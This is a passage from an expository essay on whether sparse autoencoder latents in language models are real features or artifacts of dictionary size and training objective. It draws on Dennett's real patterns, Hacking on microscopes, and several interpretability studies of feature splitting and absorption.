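where *m* is the broad latent's average squared strength and *m*ᵢ is the part of it that falls on the narrow latent's inputs. If the split has three equal parts, each scores 0.58. An analyst who compares directions would report three perfect matches, while one who compares activity with a cutoff of 0.7 would report none.

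How much the units vary therefore depends partly on further choices by the analyst, but these choices don't explain the whole difference. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. For the 1,536-latent SAE and its smaller neighbour, the figure was 57%. Changing the size therefore changed the latents far more than retraining did, so Premise 1 seems to hold.

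### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE to test whether the latents in a large enough dictionary are indivisible, as a realist might still hope. In place of activations, they used the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their larger dictionaries. The new SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, was trained to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four of them on average.

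Many of the results make sense to a reader. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

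To check that they were not just picking good examples, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest neighbour from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often compositions of latents from smaller ones.

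This is suggestive, but the meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the network does have a direction dedicated to Einstein, it could easily lie near the directions for other physicists and other Germans, because the network has reason to treat them similarly. A meta-SAE would then find the components that these directions share, and the unexplained remainder would include whatever is particular to Einstein. The matching test cannot rule this out, because the four wrong options were random latents and a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose the right one.

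A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, so the same objection applies to it. The analyst also chooses its size and sparsity level, and its training also rewards using few latents at a time. If composition is a reason to doubt the 49,152 latents, it is also a reason to doubt the 2,304 meta-latents, which a smaller meta-SAE might break down again. The method can show that one dictionary's latents can be broken down into another's, but not that the resulting parts are indivisible.

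In Peng and colleagues' work on embedding models, a latent from a small dictionary broke down into latents from a much larger one, with a far closer fit than the meta-SAE achieves on average. So latents from either size of dictionary can look like compounds of latents from the other. This doesn't prove that neither size is more basic, because the two studies used different models and the close fit comes from a single example. But it does mean that being able to break down a latent is poor evidence about which latents the network uses.

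Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

Their own tests give some support to this advice. On eight datasets, they measured how well a single latent could detect a property such as a text's language or a review's sentiment. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though not at every step. A realist could accept all of this, because the most convenient dictionary for a task need not be the most accurate one.

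### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University who works on interpretability, doubts that training would pick out a single right set of latents even under ideal conditions. He argues that an SAE's latents would not be uniquely determined even if it reconstructed every activation perfectly at a fixed sparsity level. Certain mathematical conditions guarantee uniqueness, but he thinks real networks are unlikely to meet them.

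One reason is that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on the total strength of the active latents. Take a latent with direction *d* and strength *z*. Now replace it with two latents that have the same direction and share the strength between them:

$$z\,d = z_1\,d + z_2\,d, \qquad z_1 + z_2 = z$$

The reconstruction and the penalty stay the same however the strength is divided between the two latents. For example, one latent could be active on a random half of the base64 strings and the other on the rest, and the loss would not change. TopK doesn't prevent this split, because only one of the two latents is active at a time.

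In practice this freedom has some limits, because the encoder can only divide cases along boundaries it can compute from the activation, and when a dictionary has too few latents, a spare one is more useful for representing something new than for duplicating another. Still, the objective does not rule out pointless splits. *DECODE* (2026), a study of errors in automated descriptions of latents, uses the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where the boundary between two latents is arbitrary rather than conceptual. Each latent seems to represent one clear concept when examined alone, so evaluations that consider latents one by one miss the problem.

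Incoherent splits are probably the best examples of artifacts in the sceptic's sense. The base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues were different, because distinguishing digits from letters helps a model predict the next token. It would be useful to know what share of splits is incoherent, since premise 2 is well supported if most are. If most instead resemble the base64 case, the network strongly influences where the boundaries fall.

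Potts's point is compatible with Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, because the theorem requires the activation to determine the strengths, which excludes duplicate latents from the start. To use the theorem against the artifact view, a realist has to explain why this condition is more than a convenient way to exclude rival dictionaries. One reasonable answer is that later layers can only use information they can read from the activation. Whether the remaining dictionary is unique in a real language model still depends on the theorem's other assumptions.

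The difficulty also arises outside SAEs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of the same network behaviour can coexist, even when researchers fix their goals in advance and apply strict causal criteria. The explanations differ in the algorithm they attribute to the network or in where they locate it. The paper discusses one response, that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. That may well be enough for engineering, but it does not show that the explanation identifies the network's own parts.

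### Smith's case against a catalogue of concepts

Smith's 2024 essay, written while Smith was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, is a philosophical criticism of what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model. Some researchers hoped to make models safe by compiling such a list and checking every entry.

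Smith doubted that the world comes with a natural stock of simple concepts. There seems to be no general rule for deciding whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "dog" is simple, the same problem arises for "greyhound", which a network could represent with a separate feature or with a variation on the one for dogs. The history of machine learning gives another reason for doubt, since models that were free to find their own structure have largely beaten models whose designers built in assumptions about how the world is organized.

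Adding more entries to the dictionary does not help, and may make things worse. Smith compared the growing catalogue to "Funes the Memorious", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who forgets nothing and cannot think in abstractions. Funes invents a number system in which every number has its own name, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale". The narrator tries to explain that this is the opposite of a system, because these names, unlike 365, don't show how a number is made up of hundreds, tens and units. A dictionary with a separate latent for each coloured shape likewise hides the fact that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

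The essay also questions the usual way of labeling a latent, which is to read the texts that activate it most strongly. Smith, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. When Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Labels based on the texts that activated them most strongly would have missed this, because those texts suggested something narrower. Some useful variables might not have a sensible label. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

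This is a problem for sceptics as well as realists, because many reports of splitting rely on labels like these. If the examples that activate a latent most strongly make it look more specialized than it is, two dictionaries may differ less than their labels do.

Smith's last argument comes from Dennett, who attacked the assumption that a system can only compute with what it explicitly represents. A chess program might choose a strong move because it searched thousands of positions and that move led to the best results. The program treats the move as good, but no part of it contains the reason. Dennett calls this tacit representation. Smith applied the idea to the claim that SAEs have found only a small fraction of a model's features. Researchers often infer this because a model can recite facts that have no latent, such as the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. The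 inference only works if a model needs a separate direction for every fact it can recite.

These arguments do not all support the artifact view. The question about dogs and greyhounds concerns human concepts, and a network might have a definite set of features that match none of our concepts, as Smith acknowledged. Tacit representation suggests that a catalogue of features would be incomplete, but the features in it could still be real. The comparison with Funes is closest to the argument from splitting, because it suggests that growing the dictionary can lead away from the network's structure.

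In a later review of the essay, Smith called its target "SAE realism" and said this view had once been very widespread in interpretability but had since lost much of its influence. Smith also wrote that the criticism should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong would have been a better title". Smith now considers one objection fatal. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? Philosophers call this kind of explanation the homunculus fallacy, after the idea of explaining vision by a little man in the head who watches a screen.

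The objection is strong against the view that finding a "dog" latent explains how a model understands dogs, but much weaker against the claim that networks have atomic features. One layer can write information along a direction and another can use it without the direction itself understanding anything. Smith partly grants this, calling a version with atomic features but without guaranteed human-readable meanings "more defensible", though still doubtful. Peng and colleagues defend roughly this version. The review treats SAEs as useful tools for exploring a model and finding approximate descriptions, but no longer as a way to find its true variables.

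### The comparison with microscopes

One reply to the argument from splitting is that changing the number of latents is like changing a microscope's magnification. A biologist who switches from low to high power sees different things on the same slide, but does not conclude that the cells were artifacts of the first setting. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, uses a similar idea. It describes the number of latents as a "knob" that varies the resolution at which researchers see the model. A few latents give a coarse view that is easier to understand, and adding more reveals finer detail.

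The reply is right that premise 1 proves very little alone, since what any instrument shows depends on its settings. But microscopes do produce artifacts, and for a long time people struggled to recognize them. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter first published in 1983, recounts that around 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to have a microscope in his laboratory because, he held, people who observe in poor conditions each see things in their own way. The globules that scientists saw in living tissue were artifacts of the instrument, and as late as the 1860s scientists were still seriously debating whether they were real.

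Hacking also explains why resolution matters more than magnification. Enlarging two dots into one big blur is useless, while a better instrument shows two separate dots. A larger dictionary can work like higher resolution. When it separates base64 digits from letters, it distinguishes cases that the model processes differently. An incoherent split is more like an instrument artifact, because it adds a boundary between cases that the model processes the same way.

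According to Hacking, biologists learn to tell artifacts from real structure mainly by manipulating what they are looking at. For example, they inject fluid into part of a cell and watch the needle go through the wall. They also check whether different instruments show the same thing. Small dark spots called dense bodies appear in blood platelets under both electron and fluorescence microscopes, which work on quite different physical principles. It would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same artifact in the same places.

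SAEs of different sizes do not provide this kind of independent confirmation, because they share an architecture and a training objective. If the objective favours combined latents, several sizes may contain the same combinations. Agreement between sizes is still some evidence, since many artifacts would change with size, but it is weaker than agreement between instruments that work differently, such as an SAE and a method with no sparsity penalty. Intervening on the network is also less decisive than pushing a needle through a cell wall, because even the "blue square" direction has effects in the coloured-shapes network.

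The microscope analogy has a more basic weakness. Higher magnification reveals smaller structures within what was already visible, such as the cells in a tissue, but it never fuses two neighbouring cells into a new object. Some latents nest in this way, as the base64 latents did, but Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger dictionaries that seemed to combine several from a smaller one. If those really are combinations like "blue square", the larger dictionary has rearranged what the smaller one showed, and calling its size a resolution setting is misleading.

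## The real-patterns view: several decompositions can be right

The argument from splitting assumes that a network has only one correct decomposition. The best-known alternative comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a paper about human beliefs. Most philosophers thought that beliefs were either real, like viruses, or imaginary, like banshees. Dennett wanted a position in between, in which beliefs are real because talking about them captures a pattern in what people do. He first explains what makes a pattern real with an example of printed dots.

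### Black bars and random dots

The paper shows six frames generated by one computer program. The program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It also adds random noise, from 1% in the clearest frame to 50% in the last, where the bars are invisible.

Dennett says that the last frame does not contain the bars, even though the same program made it, because a pattern has to be something that an observer could at least in principle recognize. He makes this precise by asking how many bits it takes to send a frame. Listing every dot as black or white, which he calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. A sender can often use fewer by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. On this account, a pattern is real if it gives a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

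The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If each dot has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour, an efficient list of exceptions takes about

$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

bits. That is 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50%, the list takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

You could try to cheat by naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett replies that a system of description has to work for any frame, and giving every possible frame its own name would require names 900 bits long. The same applies to an SAE that gives every activation its own latent, because its dictionary is as long as the data. We can therefore fault such a dictionary for failing to compress the data, without assuming that there are atomic features.

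### Two observers with different error rates

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones sees the bars and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his rule is much harder to calculate. Both get rich by allowing for their error rates when they choose their odds.

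Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion. Jones can answer that an illusion would have left him broke, and that his simple rule lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. Which pattern is better to use depends on how much harm errors do and how much work the calculations take. Engineers likewise accept some error to make calculation easier when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

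Brown's pattern builds on Jones's, so the two patterns are easy to reconcile. In a harder case, both men interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in outline but sometimes predict different things, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each man is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can use his mistakes to improve his interpretation. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same behaviour, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He does not think every interpretation is acceptable, since some can be defended only with increasingly far-fetched excuses for their failed predictions.

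His other main example is the Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all other cells go off. This rule determines everything that happens. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and other groups, called eaters, destroy them. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict much of what will happen without applying the rule to every cell, although stray debris sometimes makes the prediction wrong.

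A big enough Game of Life grid could contain a computer that plays chess. You could then predict the grid by updating trillions of cells, or by working out a good chess move. Dennett treats the higher-level descriptions as capturing real patterns, although the game's rule is defined only in terms of cells.

### Where Dennett's view stands

Dennett places his view among four others. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, and that people's behaviour gives a noisy view of a clean pattern there. Donald Davidson was a milder realist, who compared two correct interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, held that the pattern exists only in the minds of those who see it. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find something so much better that people would stop thinking beliefs exist.

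Dennett objects to Rorty that people have become rich by selling astrology, but nobody has by betting on it. He disagrees more subtly with Davidson, who compares rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Switching scales never changes a weather forecast, but Dennett's two interpreters, Brown and Jones, sometimes make different predictions about Ella.

Feature realism is closest to Fodor's position, because it takes latents to be an imperfect view of a clean list inside the network. Dennett's second set of frames counts against inferring a sharp source from a sharp pattern. He scattered black dots around five centres, which blurred the edges, then repeatedly picked small groups of dots and gave each group its majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no part of the process printed bars. Similarly, a latent that is active only on Arabic text is not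 proof that the network has an equally sharp unit for Arabic, because the threshold in the SAE's encoder could have sharpened a more gradual difference.

### Dictionaries as descriptions

An SAE can serve as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each activation, the sender then says which latents are active and how strongly, and adds whatever correction is needed to make the result exact. The total length is

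$$L = L_{\text{dictionary}} + L_{\text{codes}} + L_{\text{errors}}$$

A small dictionary, like Jones's bars, takes few bits to send but leaves large errors, while a larger one, like Brown's rule, takes more bits and leaves smaller errors. The bit map lists every activation, rounded to a fixed precision. Descriptions that use dictionaries of several different sizes can be shorter than this list, and each of those dictionaries then passes Dennett's test.

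Counting bits this way also distinguishes useful splits from wasteful ones. When Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into three, naming the active one took up to 1.58 extra bits each time. The split still shortens the total description if the finer latents reduce the corrections by more than that. Splitting a latent into two random halves also adds a bit each time but leaves the corrections as long as before, so the total description gets longer. The sparsity penalty does not reflect this increase.

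### Coloured shapes in bits

In the coloured-shapes network, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both reproduce every activation exactly, so there are no errors to send. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, naming one of them takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The six-latent code names one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, or again 3.17 bits. The only difference is that one dictionary stores six directions and the other nine. If each direction takes *B* bits, the totals for *N* items are

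$$6B + 3.17N \quad\text{and}\quad 9B + 3.17N$$

so the six-latent dictionary is shorter however many items there are.

Counting active latents gives the opposite result because it assumes that every active latent takes the same number of bits to identify. But identifying one latent out of nine takes twice as many bits as identifying one out of three.

Now suppose every circle is red, every square green and every triangle blue. A dictionary with three compound latents needs only log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per item.

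| Dictionary | Directions stored | Active latents | Bits per item, all nine equally common | Bits per item, three fixed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Nine coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Three coloured shapes | 3 | 1 | not possible | 1.58 |

The six-latent code could also reach 1.58 bits, because colour now determines shape, but it would still store twice as many directions as the three-compound code. The best dictionary changed because the data did, while the analyst's tastes and purposes stayed the same. This is a good answer to the claim that the choice between dictionaries is arbitrary.

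It is only a partial answer. Suppose that 90% of items belong to the three favoured pairings and the rest are spread evenly over the other six. A code with nine compound latents then takes 2.15 bits per item, while naming colour and shape separately still takes 3.17. If a direction consists of 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the compound code saves more bits than its three extra directions take up after about 47,000 items. SAEs train on millions or billions of activations, so even a weak correlation would justify compound latents. However, a short table of common pairings would give the six-latent code the same saving and add very few bits, though an ordinary SAE has no way to store one. The shortest description therefore depends partly on what kinds of description the analyst allows.

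The example has an even shorter description. An SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and this vector could be the activation for a red circle. The SAE then needs only four latents, two that change red to green or blue and two that change the circle to a square or triangle. This dictionary stores five vectors instead of six and still takes 3.17 bits per item when all nine coloured shapes are equally common. Any of the nine could be the starting point, so there are nine equally good dictionaries of this kind.

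The network was built with a direction for red and none for "green instead of red", so the shortest description of its activations does not list its features. This result, like the other ambiguities in this example, depends on fixed strengths. The nine short dictionaries all treat colour and shape as separate choices. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, makes a similar point about physics, where theories at different scales describe very different objects. He argues that real patterns explain only part of how these theories fit together, and that the rest is explained by mathematical structure being more fundamental than objects. Applied to networks, this suggests that the independence of colour and shape may be a firmer fact than any particular list of directions.

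### Training for short descriptions

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose using description length to choose between SAEs. They argue that rewarding only accuracy and sparsity leads to extremely wide dictionaries with very few active latents, and that using description length can prevent some undesirable splitting. They also want each latent's contribution to be understandable on its own, because a short code is of little use if people can't interpret its parts separately.

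They tried this on images of handwritten digits. The best latents stood for substantial line segments. Latents for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments did worse, as expected from the calculation for coloured shapes. Memorized digits make the dictionary too long, while fragments make the description of each image too long. The result shows that a middle level of detail can suit the data best, although images of digits are far simpler than a language model's activations.

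Description length compares whole dictionaries, but researchers often want to know whether a single latent is real. Suñé and Martínez (2019) raise this problem for science in general in *Real patterns and indispensability*. Geneticists study stretches of DNA where a certain pair of letters is unusually common. Knowing where these stretches are is not enough to reconstruct the whole genome, but they are still a real pattern in it. Similarly, a base64 latent could capture something real even if the rest of its dictionary were poor.

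### Applications to language models

The fullest published discussion of Dennett and language models concerns grammar rather than SAEs. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) argues that grammatical notions such as "subject" are real patterns in both people and language models. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is" behaves as if it had identified the subject. The notion of a subject can help predict this behaviour even if no single part of the network corresponds to it.

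In one of the replies published with the article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière says he thinks the idea of a real pattern is too broad, because it would include many stable statistical regularities. He would single out algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that the network carries out, and test for them by intervention. For example, researchers could run a model on a sentence about one key and copy the part of the activation that seems to encode "singular" into a run on the sentence about several keys. If that part does encode number, the model should now predict "is". Millière adds that the match between network and algorithm must be fairly simple and must hold for new inputs and interventions. Otherwise, a complicated enough match could link any network to any algorithm.

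Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether linguistic patterns are in the language or in the head. They also objected to the comparison with the Game of Life, because in the game complicated patterns arise from a simple rule, whereas in linguistics a neat theory describes a messy system. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. Futrell and Mahowald also doubt that interpretability will give Millière clean answers about which algorithms a network uses, and suggest that researchers may have to get used to "shades of gray".

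This debate shows how a pattern can be real without being a unit of the network. It gives weaker support to the claim that SAE latents are real, because the case for grammar rests on decades of successful predictions, while most latents have only a short label and a list of examples.

In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke asks whether a pattern researchers find is in the model or in the tool they used to find it. In principle, you could read all the prime numbers out of an endless row of zeros by picking the second, third, fifth and so on, but the information about primes would come from you. Similarly, a mind-reader who knew German could find activity in Goedecke's brain that matches German verbs, even though he cannot recognize them himself. The cleverer the tool, the less we can learn about the model from what it finds. He would not trust a pattern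 until someone had strengthened or weakened it and seen the model's behaviour change.

An SAE is safer than the mind-reader in one respect, because each latent applies only a weighted sum and a threshold to the activation and so cannot do much computation of its own. But the dictionary as a whole can hold a lot of information. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary uses about 67 million numbers to describe the activity of 512 neurons. Unlike reconstruction error and sparsity, description length takes the dictionary's size into account.

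### Whether the test lets in too much

Dennett's test is very easy to pass. An SAE with no latents, only its constant vector, already shortens the description if the activations cluster around some point other than zero. Almost any trained SAE will do better than that, whatever its size and settings. If passing the test were enough to make a dictionary right, nearly every dictionary would be right, and the real-patterns view would have almost no content.

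James McAllister, a philosopher of science, presses a more general version of this objection. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, starts from the fact that any data can be written as any pattern you like plus a remainder:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)$$

The same is true of dictionaries. Even one with random directions describes every activation exactly if the sender is allowed to add a correction.

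Scientists often find several patterns in the same data. Measurements of sea height, for instance, show a bulge at the equator, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also show broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and local differences due to tides, currents and other causes. The local patterns are more complicated than the bulge but leave smaller errors. McAllister sees no objective point at which such patterns stop being evidence of something in the world, so he concludes that all patterns in data are real if any are. An earlier paper of his, *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), further concludes that the world contains all possible structures.

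The sea example is good evidence for accepting several patterns at once, but it does not show that all patterns are equally good. If you subtract a random string from the data and call the string a pattern, you have to send both the string and an equally irregular remainder. This takes more bits than sending the data itself, so the string fails Dennett's test. A dictionary of random directions also fails if sending it takes more bits than it saves in corrections.

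McAllister also argues that compression cannot identify which patterns have real causes. Suppose a real cause produces the pattern that best compresses the data from an experiment. By changing the other causes at work, we could make a spurious pattern compress the new data better, even though the first cause is still there. This is a fair objection to treating the best compression as a list of causes, but it is less of a problem for Dennett, who asks only whether a pattern is in the data. Also, the spurious pattern can compress the new data better only if the new causes produce something that resembles it, and then it is no longer spurious in those data.

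Under the real-patterns view, then, too many mediocre patterns count as real. A random dictionary may fail the test, but a badly trained SAE usually passes. Philosophers have proposed several stricter tests.

### Stricter tests

The most common proposal is that a real pattern must be projectible, meaning it must support predictions about cases outside the data in which someone found it. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, holds that real patterns are the ones we cannot do without in such generalizations. He also expects a real object to show up in more than one kind of data, as temperature does. The only evidence for gliders is the grid, which is one reason he finds the Game of Life misleading. This expectation, like Hacking's point about microscopes that work differently, favours latents that methods other than SAEs also find.

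Projectibility can be a reason to reject the decomposition that compresses the data best. Suppose an analyst has seen only red circles, green squares and blue triangles, and has chosen the three compound latents. If the analyst later encounters a blue circle, those latents cannot represent it, but the six-latent code can without modification. The analyst could have discovered this earlier by testing the network on unusual combinations. Real patterns are always patterns in some data, and interpretability researchers can choose inputs that separate properties which usually occur together.

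McAllister objects that every pattern is present in new data with some amount of noise, so projectibility depends on an arbitrary limit on that noise. Researchers can at least compare a dictionary's errors on new text with those of a simpler description, such as the constant vector alone. But several dictionaries can pass this test, because the single base64 latent and the three finer ones should all help to describe base64 strings that the SAE has never seen.

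Ladyman and Don Ross (2007), in *Every Thing Must Go*, added a second condition to remove redundant patterns. Roughly, a pattern does not count if a simpler one lets us compute the same data. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any data set, and that we have no reason to think the world is so tidy. Suñé and Martínez show that the condition also lets in patterns it should exclude. They imagine a data set consisting of two copies of a random 600-megabyte string. The first 200 megabytes of that string are a real pattern because they occur twice. But if you attach 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to them, the padded version also passes, because it contains useful information and no simpler pattern can reproduce the whole data set.

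Their replacement compares what two patterns contribute. Write *K*(*D* | *P*) for the length of the shortest program that produces the data *D* when it has *P* as an input. A pattern *Q* is dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that

$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

In words, *Q* adds nothing to *P*, and *P* is simpler. A pattern is real if it carries information about some data set and is not dispensable for it. The padded string fails this test because the unpadded one carries the same information.

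This stricter test works sensibly for feature splitting. If a base64 latent splits into two random halves, the halves are dispensable because they add nothing to the original and are more complicated. The latents for digits, letters and encoded text pass the test because they contain information that the broad latent lacks. The broad latent probably passes too, because the three narrow latents together may contain everything it does but are not simpler. So both the 512-latent and the 4,096-latent descriptions of base64 can pass.

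The formal definition is less helpful with the coloured shapes. The nine-latent dictionary and the one with four changes and a starting point carry the same information, and a short program can convert either into the other, so they are almost equally complex. The definition still rejects whichever is slightly more complex, but Suñé and Martínez note that complexity is only fixed up to a constant that depends on the programming language. For two descriptions this close, the choice of language could decide which one counts as real, so it is more sensible to treat them as two versions of the same pattern.

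Millhouse (2021) asks instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If a short program can do the interpreting faithfully, the system has the pattern in a strong sense. This test rightly rejects the claim that a row of zeros contains the prime numbers, because the program would have to contain all the information about primes. But it doesn't help in choosing a dictionary size, because the "blue", "square" and "blue square" latents are all about equally easy to read. Each needs only one weighted sum and one threshold.

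None of these tests picks out a single dictionary for a network. They rule out random splits, padding and patterns that exist only in the tool, but they allow both broad and narrow latents. A realist could also require units to be indivisible, but would have to defend that requirement separately, because a description can succeed whether or not its units are indivisible.

### Whether a real pattern is a cause

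Dennett thinks that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right kind has also found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best explanation is that more people in New York would understand it. Changing the sign's meaning changes the crowd much more reliably than changing the colour of its letters. Meaning therefore affects the crowd, even though it isn't part of any law of physics.

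But the example includes what would happen if someone changed the sign, as well as successful prediction. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle by hand does not cause one. A network's activations could contain a similar pattern. Suppose a network records whether a text is in French, and French texts usually come from one website. A latent could track the website, shorten the description of the activations and work well on new text, even though later layers used only the language.

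Other writers on real patterns are more cautious about causes. Ladyman denies that gliders are causes, since the computer running the simulation causes everything that happens in it. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that a language model can capture what is possible and necessary in a language without revealing all the causes behind it. McAllister treats a pattern in data as evidence of a cause, not as a cause itself.

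Compression can show that a latent captures some order in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses that order. Several latents may pass this test, as "blue" and "blue square" both do in the coloured-shapes network. Calling just one of them the cause requires a further reason, such as a better match between the size of the cause and the size of its effect.

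## Whether splitting comes from the network or from the training objective

Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into latents for digits, letters and encoded text. This may have happened because the network has no general base64 feature, or because the training objective breaks up broad latents regardless of the network. In June 2026, Dorrell argued for the second explanation by working out what a dictionary must look like when no small change can improve it.

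### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both stay as they are

Dorrell studies the usual loss with a sparsity penalty but leaves out the encoder, so the strengths can take whatever non-negative values are best for each input. The results therefore describe an ideal that real SAEs only approximate.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs with direction *a* and a latent for labradors with direction *b*. All labradors are dogs, so the second latent is never active without the first. Now add a small amount ε of the dog direction to the labrador direction. The reconstruction stays the same if the strength of "dog" falls to compensate:

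$$z_{\text{dog}}\,a + z_{\text{lab}}\,b = (z_{\text{dog}} - \varepsilon z_{\text{lab}})\,a + z_{\text{lab}}\,(b + \varepsilon a)$$

The new labrador direction is slightly too long. Shrinking it back to length one raises the labrador strength by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between *a* and *b*. The total strength therefore changes by

$$-\varepsilon\, z_{\text{lab}}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

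This is a saving unless the two directions are identical, so the original pair cannot be an optimum.

The change would be less attractive if "labrador" were sometimes active alone. On those inputs the strength of "dog" would have to go below zero. The SAE could avoid this by raising "dog" on every input and subtracting the same amount from its constant vector, but it would then pay a higher penalty everywhere. Comparing this cost with the saving gives the right-hand half of Dorrell's condition for two latents:

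$$\min_{z_{\text{dog}}=0}\frac{z_{\text{lab}}}{\bar z_{\text{lab}}} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_{\text{dog}}=0}\frac{z_{\text{lab}}}{\bar z_{\text{lab}}}$$

The bar means an average over all inputs, while the minimum and maximum are over only the inputs where "dog" is inactive. The left half of the condition comes from making the opposite change, and it rules out latents with very similar directions that are never inactive on the same input. With more latents, the condition compares each latent with all the others at once.

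For our pair, "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is, so the right-hand side is zero and the condition fails for any two different directions. Splitting fixes this by giving each breed its own latent. "Poodle" can still reach its full strength when "labrador" is zero, so the condition holds. Absorption fixes it by keeping "dog" but setting it to zero on labradors. Dorrell points out that this is also splitting, with "dog" now meaning any dog whose breed has no latent of its own.

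Leaving out the labrador latent doesn't give a clean "dog" latent either. Dorrell shows that the optimal "dog" latent would then include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions were perpendicular in the network.

The condition also affects the coloured shapes, because every input there has a colour. A set of perpendicular categories is unstable if every input activates one of them, since the constant vector can replace part of their contribution. The six-latent dictionary that matches the network would therefore be unstable under this objective, even if a latent for blue squares were not an option.

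### How large the gap has to be

The condition rules out strict nesting, but a small gap in the broad latent's activity can be enough to satisfy it. The size of the gap depends on the feature strengths. If "dog" and "labrador" both always have strength 1, the training loss keeps falling until the labrador direction contains the whole dog direction and "dog" is inactive on every labrador.

If the strengths vary independently, the change soon starts to cause errors on inputs where the dog strength is low. Take two perpendicular directions whose strengths on labradors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a small penalty, the best amount *t* of the dog direction to add is roughly

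$$t \approx \sqrt{2\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.02, *t* is 0.2, and the "dog" latent does not activate on about 10% of labradors. An analyst would probably still recognize it as a dog latent. Dorrell's result is therefore compatible with latents that are almost nested, and nesting is disrupted most when strengths are fixed.

### The check on GPT-2

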